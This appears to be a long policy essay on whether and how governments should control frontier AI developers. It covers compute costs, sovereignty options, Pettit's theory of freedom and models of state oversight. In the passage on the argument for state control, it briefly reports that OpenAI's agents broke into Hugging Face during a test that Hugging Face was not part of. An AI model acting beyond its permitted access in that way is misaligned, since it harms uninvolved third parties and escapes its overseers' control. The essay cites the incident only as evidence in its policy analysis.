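Money and customers can come from many countries, but some will have ties to governments. Mistral borrowed $830 million for its main data centre from seven banks. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, lists Britain's HSBC and Japan's MUFG among them, but also Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, which belong to the French public sector. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that five large European organisations, including the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts, have bought capacity in advance. Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European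 capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). If the US government forced Microsoft to withdraw, Mistral would keep the machines but lose revenue it needs to pay for them.

### Scaling Mistral up to Colossus 2

Mistral's main data centre has 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis site has 946 megawatts, or 21.5 times as much. Multiplying Mistral's chip count by the same factor gives about 297,000.

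That number is probably too low, because the two power figures seem to measure different things. Epoch counts only the power for the computing hardware, which it calls IT power. Linklaters describes the 44 megawatts as Mistral's "powered capacity" and doesn't say whether it includes cooling. Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 chips, so its IT power is about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Mistral's figure is 3.2 kilowatts per chip, although most of the chips are the same model.

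Cooling would explain most of that difference. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes by default that a site's total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power. If Mistral's 44 megawatts is a total, matching Colossus 2 would take about 32 times as many chips as Mistral has there. Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. NVIDIA describes an earlier Mistral deployment of 18,000 GB200 chips as already running, and if Mistral has those as well, the multiple drops to about 14.

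| Basis for the price | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's loan, at about $60,000 per chip | 297,000 | $18 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, at about $81,000 per chip | 297,000 | $24 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of Colossus 2 | 440,000 | $36 billion |
| Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt | Enough for 946 megawatts | $38 billion |

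The loan gives the lowest price because it paid for only part of the project, as Mistral's law firm, Gide, says. The best estimate of the cost of matching the whole site is about $36 billion. In September Mistral raised €3 billion, which it called the largest equity investment ever in a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026). That would cover about a tenth of the cost.

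Electricity would cost much less than the chips and buildings, which come to about $7 billion a year if they last five years on average. With a fifth more power for cooling, the site would use about 10 terawatt-hours a year at full load, which would cost $800 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial electricity prices at roughly twice American ones, so a European site might pay $1.6 billion.

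xAI began clearing land in February 2025 and had all 946 megawatts by the middle of June 2026. Mistral hopes to have up to a gigawatt by 2030, but the frontier will not wait. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had already overtaken Colossus 2 by November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading site in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

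### Rising spending against better algorithms

Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French research group, estimated that each year the cost of training a frontier model grows about 2.4-fold, while the cost of matching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold.

Together, these trends let a developer save a lot of money by accepting a delay. Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million to train today. A year from now, a follower could match it for $25 million, about a tenth of the $240 million that the leaders would then be spending on something better. In general, a delay of *t* years divides the cost by (4 × 2.4)^*t*, which is about 5 for nine months and about 90 for two years.

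The final training run may be cheaper than these trends suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders' estimates of this compute had typically been too high. Estimates of training costs often rely on those figures.

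Mistral's 13,800 chips, running at a third of their rated speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Mistral therefore has enough hardware for a training run of that size, so something other than a hardware shortage must explain much of its lag.

The most likely explanation is knowledge, and the compute needed to discover it. Kaplan says better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on an online forum, guesses that they account for 60 to 80 percent of progress. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The leading developers also keep many of their methods secret, so a follower has to repeat the experiments, hire people who know the results, or wait for someone to publish them.

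Algorithmic progress makes it affordable to build a model as good as last year's, as Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude, but it does little to help a newcomer catch up with companies that can run far more experiments. For countries that mainly fear losing access to foreign models, a model nine months behind the frontier at a fifth of the price may be a good bargain.

### What each proposal would change

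Some proposals remove a tie to a state, some divide it among several states, and some only make a government less likely to use its power.

| Proposal | Tie it removes | Tie it spreads | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run stored open weights at home | Foreign control over the running copy | None | Chips, new versions and the home government |
| Buy from suppliers in rival states | None | Access to models | Each government's power over its own supplier |
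| Guarantee access by treaty | None | None | All the supplier's ties, with limits on their use |
| Move to a neutral country | Some of the old home state's legal authority | None | The new home state, chips and customers |
| Move offshore | None in practice | None | The flag state, chips, fuel and customers |
| Build a joint laboratory | Control by any one member, if well designed | Money, staff, sites and legal control | American power over chips |

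### Running and storing models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski think training frontier models is unrealistic for every country except the United States and China. To protect users, they recommend that an organisation have at least two suppliers, preferably from rival states, and an open-weight model it can run in its own country. The organisation should regularly practise switching to that model. They also recommend that governments store the weights themselves, because a state can close a download site as easily as it can close a developer's service.

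They estimate that national infrastructure for running models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve Kimi K3. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, 64 would cost about $5 million, so $100 million would pay for about 19 such groups. That might be enough for a government's most sensitive work, but probably not for a whole economy.

The strategy is affordable, and most of it could start immediately. But it protects a model's users much more than its developer, and stored copies still become outdated.

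### Access guarantees and the Galileo precedent

Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access like those for energy and defence supplies. A supplier's government would publish its criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if it cut them off.

Under a treaty of this kind, a government could still restrict access to a model, but doing so would be more awkward. A promise of notice is probably more credible than a promise of permanent access, because a government can give notice and still impose the restriction later. Ninety days' notice in June 2026 would have given a hospital time to switch models. A government can also attach conditions to a guarantee, as the United States did with the Gulf states' chip purchases.

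The history of satellite navigation suggests that even allies may not trust such promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They think AI guarantees would be even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

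Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, gave users the kind of protection that AI customers now want. An ordinary phone can use satellites from several systems, so it can still find its location if one government switches off its own. But European governments approved Galileo in 2002, and it offered no services until 2016. Its signal was still useful after those 14 years, but a language model designed to match the frontier of 2026 would be badly outdated by 2040.

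Galileo also shows that a shared system can exclude a country that helped pay for it. When Britain left the European Union, it lost access to Galileo's encrypted signal for governments.

### A neutral country or the open sea

Moving to a neutral country changes a developer's legal home and, if the computers move too, the state that can close its data centre. But a developer in Switzerland would still need American chips. The country a developer leaves can also keep some power over it. After Manus moved to Singapore, Chinese officials still forced Meta to undo its purchase of the company.

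A ship would be worse. On the high seas, it is under the authority of the state whose flag it flies, and any country's warships may board it if it has no nationality. In 2000, the company HavenCo tried a smaller version of the idea and began renting out servers on an old sea fort off the English coast, but it attracted few customers and closed in 2008. A floating rival to Colossus 2 would need about a gigawatt of power, regular fuel and fast data links, nearly all of which would come from some state's territory.

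Computers in orbit would not escape either. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it.

### A joint laboratory

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies pool money to build shared infrastructure for frontier AI. It estimates that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a training run on it, so sharing the cluster saves the most. But the United States could still stop a project that it led.

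A laboratory run by middle powers would spread control more widely. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN is a treaty organisation in which each member state has one vote, and agreements with Switzerland and France protect its premises from the authorities of both countries.

An AI laboratory would need stronger protection, because a host government under pressure might break its agreement. It would need complete sites in at least two member states and copies of the model's weights in others. Members would have to decide by majority, so that none had a veto. No member could contribute so much money that its departure would end the project. If eight states split the $36 billion for one large site equally, each would pay $4.5 billion. If one left, the other seven would each pay about $5.1 billion, which they could probably afford.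 A second site of the same size would double these amounts.

Speed would be a serious problem. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. The European Union already plans four or five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have roughly as many chips as Colossus 2 has now, but separate consortia will run them. Member governments would have to agree on one model, and on who could use it, much faster than they usually agree on projects of that size.

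The laboratory would still need American chips. Its best protection would be to make a cut-off harmful to the United States as well. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members of the laboratory, they could threaten to withhold lithography machines, chipmaking materials and memory in return. Their own dependence on the United States would weaken this threat. Washington could still block the laboratory's next model, but it would risk the supply of chips to its own developers.

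## Should a frontier model be free of state control?

A frontier model should be subject to the law because it can hurt people who never chose to use it, and because its developer would otherwise answer mainly to the company's owners. But that does not justify the private requests and unexplained orders that the US government relied on in 2026. A developer that must follow published rules, and can appeal, depends much less on keeping an official happy.

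### The argument for state control

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier model can seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Only a government can lawfully force a developer to prevent that harm, and voters can remove a government that does the job badly.
3. Developers should therefore answer to governments.

The first premise is well supported. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in which Hugging Face had no part. But the premise justifies government control only over dangers such as hacking and weapons, not over what a model says about abortion or Taiwan.

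The claim about force is also sound. Insurers and customers can pressure a developer but cannot order it to stop, and a developer that holds back a model on its own may lose business to less careful rivals. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah conceded much of this at the Vatican in May. According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Olah said that competition and money influence developers, so they cannot set the ethical limits of their systems alone.

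The claim about voters is weaker, because elections happen every few years and cover many issues, and voters cannot punish a decision they have never heard of. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing models, which undermines the democratic argument for letting officials review them.

Voters in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cannot remove their rulers, but the results of state control can still justify some of it. A Chinese regulator that stops a model from helping someone make a virus protects people in China and abroad. But a rule against discussing the Tiananmen killings mainly protects the rulers from criticism, so preventing public harm does not justify it.

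Fried adds to the Pentagon's case against letting suppliers limit military use by pointing out that, if each supplier sets its own limits, a military operation could comply with one company's terms and break another's. This is a good reason to have common rules, but it does not show that a defence secretary should set them alone, because Congress could write them.

### The case against

Retaliation is the best-documented danger of state control. Judge Lin found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, though the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the designation it reviewed. Officials who can stop a harmful model can also stop one because its developer criticized the government, and unless they publish their reasons, outsiders will struggle to tell why a model was stopped.

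State control can also make surveillance easier. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics, and a government with staff inside a developer might read those conversations without a warrant. The law can reduce this risk, because testers do not need customers' messages to find out whether a model can break into a computer network.

Secret favours are harder to prevent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that without a common standard each developer has to negotiate with Washington on its own. A company that officials call a trusted partner has an advantage in winning contracts, and one they have just punished can hardly refuse a request. Smaller developers may never learn what their rivals agreed to.

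State control could also contribute to an arms race. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the United States and China each interpret the other's controls as military preparation. Chinese analysts point to Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, while American analysts often treat Chinese developers as de facto state companies. Each government then has a reason to tighten its own control. But companies would race even without government encouragement, and a government that cannot restrain its developers cannot credibly promise another country that they will slow down.

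People outside the United States have the clearest complaint about state control. They make up about 96 percent of the world's population and very few of them can vote in American elections, yet a US government order can cut off their access to a model overnight.

Finally, a government that takes control of a frontier developer might ruin it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, imagines officials forcing a company to remove a model's refusals. A few senior researchers resign, the remaining staff slow down and investors become nervous. The government rescues the company and ends up in charge of a developer that is no longer at the frontier. Anthropic has since fared better than this fictional company, and still has the top-ranked model despite the Pentagon's ban and the June order. But nobody forced Anthropic to retrain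 a model against its researchers' convictions, which is what starts the decline in the story.

### Who would a free developer answer to?

If a developer were free of all state control, its owners would have the final say. At Meta, that would largely mean Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Customers and employees could still limit the owners' freedom by leaving. But if a criminal used the model to steal a hospital's records, the patients would have no influence over the developer and no court in which to sue it.

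Fried recounts that *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May letter to the Catholic Church about AI, rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". The Pope was writing about companies, but the principle applies to governments too. The Commerce Department was able to shut down a model by letter, but that does not show it had the right to do so.

### Pettit's open doors

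The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom helps to separate acceptable from unacceptable control. It belongs to republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. In this tradition, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. A kind master may leave an enslaved person alone for years, but that person is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

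In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit describes open doors with a doorkeeper. You can go through any of them, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. On 1 July Anthropic could again offer Fable 5 worldwide, but the Commerce Department was still like the doorkeeper because it could send another letter.

Pettit accepts that a state needs power to protect people from domination by companies, for example when an employer can fire workers at will. The difficulty is to stop the state from dominating people itself.

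The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that officials can use their judgment without having arbitrary power. Congress lets the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set interest rates as it thinks best, but the bank must answer for how well it serves publicly known goals. Similarly, a government scientist could use judgment in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, if they had to apply a known standard and defend the decision.

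Republican political theorists disagree about what makes power non-arbitrary. Some think it is enough that effective, publicly known rules constrain it. Others, including Pettit, think the people under the power must share control of it. China's filing system for chatbots is less arbitrary on the first view because its pass marks are published, but it is arbitrary on the second because Chinese citizens have no equal share in controlling it.

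Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose from a government decision should have good reason to think they were just unlucky, rather than that the system was rigged against them. Anthropic had little reason to think it was just unlucky in June, when the government did not publish its evidence and reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models. If a court had heard the evidence and upheld the order under a general rule, Anthropic would have lost the same sales but had much less reason to suspect hostility.

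Even when officials are reliably gentle, a developer must stay in their favour to remain safe from interference, which can change its behaviour even if no order ever comes. So being free of state control is different from being safe from interference, although some critics say the first is only a more complicated name for the second.

A more damaging objection is that a government could regulate every detail of a developer's work under fair, published rules and leave the developer almost no choices. Pettit's theory is therefore a better guide to how a state should control a model than to how much control it should have.

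It also leaves out foreigners, since American elections give Americans some control over the Commerce Department but give a hospital in Lyon none. Pettit argues elsewhere for an international order in which peoples do not dominate one another, but no such order yet covers AI.

### Six forms of control

| Form | Who decides | Are the reasons public? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Officials who hold the shares or board seats | Rarely, since boards meet in private | Other shareholders, on narrow grounds |
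| Soft nationalization | Several agencies and the leader's staff | Often not | The company, if there is a formal order to challenge |
| Licensing by statute | An agency that applies criteria set by a legislature | Usually, apart from secrets | The applicant, and others if the law allows |
| Independent regulator | Appointed experts whom politicians cannot easily remove | Usually | The company, and sometimes the public |
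| Courts | Judges | Yes, apart from sealed evidence | The losing side |
| International supervision | Inspectors and a council of states | Partly | Mostly states |

These forms can overlap. An independent regulator could issue licences, for example, and a court could review them.

### State ownership

On 18 June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that votes and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

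OpenAI proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. At its March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to do the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would, according to Tom's Hardware. The government already has a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

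Techdirt sees such a stake as something a company must give up to avoid political attacks. That suspicion is understandable, because the offer became public days after the White House had limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake privately for months, so the limit on the release cannot have been the original reason for the offer.

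Either plan would give the government a conflict of interest because, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about limiting OpenAI's models. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. If only OpenAI gave up shares, the government could profit from delaying a competitor.

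A 5 percent stake would also give voters little control, whereas with half the votes they could block almost anything. But unless the law protected the fund from politicians, each new administration would control those votes, including administrations that Sanders's supporters dislike. The promised income is also uncertain. Sanders's office suggests an annual dividend of $1,000 for every American, which would cost about $340 billion, or nearly 5 percent of the fund. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable and that the bill is unlikely to become law.

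### Soft nationalization

A government can also take control of a company gradually while it stays in private hands, which is called soft nationalization. Officials might begin with reports and inspections, then place staff inside the company, require security clearances, approve its customers and decide who gets scarce chips. They might later demand board seats or a "golden share", a share that lets them veto major decisions. No single step looks like a takeover, and officials can choose whichever measures fit the latest crisis.

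The Cairo Review says this process has already begun in the United States and predicts that it will continue through improvised responses to crises. It describes three stages: the government first learns what developers are doing, then sets conditions on what they may release, and finally brings their work into its own secret programmes. The government would formally seize companies only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. China has less need to seize companies because it already has many ways to steer them, and a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs.

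The term "soft nationalization" can be too broad. Banks and airlines also send reports to the government, and nobody thinks this nationalizes them. The term is fair once officials make decisions the company would normally make, such as choosing its customers. On Pettit's account, soft nationalization is the most worrying of the six forms, because power can grow without a law defining it or a clear order anyone can challenge.

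### Licences, regulators and courts

Under a licensing law, a developer would need approval before releasing certain models. American drug law works this way. The maker submits its evidence, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides under standards set by Congress, and the maker can challenge a refusal. The main drawback is delay. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within about ten months of accepting the application, and a language model could be out of date by then. A costly process would also favour large developers.

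An independent regulator could set rules and inspect developers without approving each release. The EU's AI Office resembles this in some respects. RUSI contrasts its powers, which are set out in published law, with the classified threshold in Trump's June order. Developers can also challenge its fines before the EU's Court of Justice. But the AI Office is not fully independent, because it is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European industry. Independence can also be fragile. In 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent.

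Courts do best at giving public reasons for decisions and allowing appeals. But they usually act after the damage is done, know little about AI and often defer to the government on national security. They work better as a check on another body than as the main supervisor.

A sensible American law would combine these forms. Congress would set the criteria, an agency would apply them, and judges would hear appeals. In an emergency, the agency could suspend a model immediately, but it would have to give written reasons within days and get a judge's approval to extend the suspension beyond two weeks. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. The government might still have issued the June order under such a law, but it would have had to explain why it left similar models alone. The law could also let foreign customers appeal.

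### International supervision

National laws cannot solve the problem that foreigners have no vote. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. That agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and can report violations to the United Nations.

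Weights are harder to track than uranium, but inspectors could monitor large data centres. The Cairo Review recommends starting with a few narrow subjects, such as reporting incidents and giving notice before releasing models with dangerous hacking or biological skills. These steps would be useful even if the United States and China kept competing. But inspectors would answer to governments, as would a multinational laboratory, so an ordinary user in Kenya would have a voice only through Kenya's government, if Kenya had a seat.

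### Who wants what in 2026

In Washington, positions do not follow party lines. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but three days later he told reporters that a public stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning.

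The companies accept some state authority but want limits. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman believes an elected government should outrank "unelected private companies". He also called the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" and said that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, a limit much like one of Anthropic's.

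Anthropic apparently supports a legal power to block model releases. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026), who considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control, says with disgust that the company would have regulators step in when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. California's SB 53 uses the same number in its definition of catastrophic risk. Ordinary liability law would still apply below that threshold, so it would not give companies permission to harm fewer people.

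In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership and small government stakes, arguing that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical ideas deserve support. But he accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, including AI developers. Schneier on Security supports Sanders's aims of democratic control and shared wealth but prefers a different remedy.

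The debate over ownership has spread beyond the United States. In Singapore, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied that the state should be a referee and provide controlled settings for testing new tools. In France, the government's advisory council on AI was more concerned about foreign control. It described the June shutdown as "the materialization of the kill switch" (quoted in Fried).
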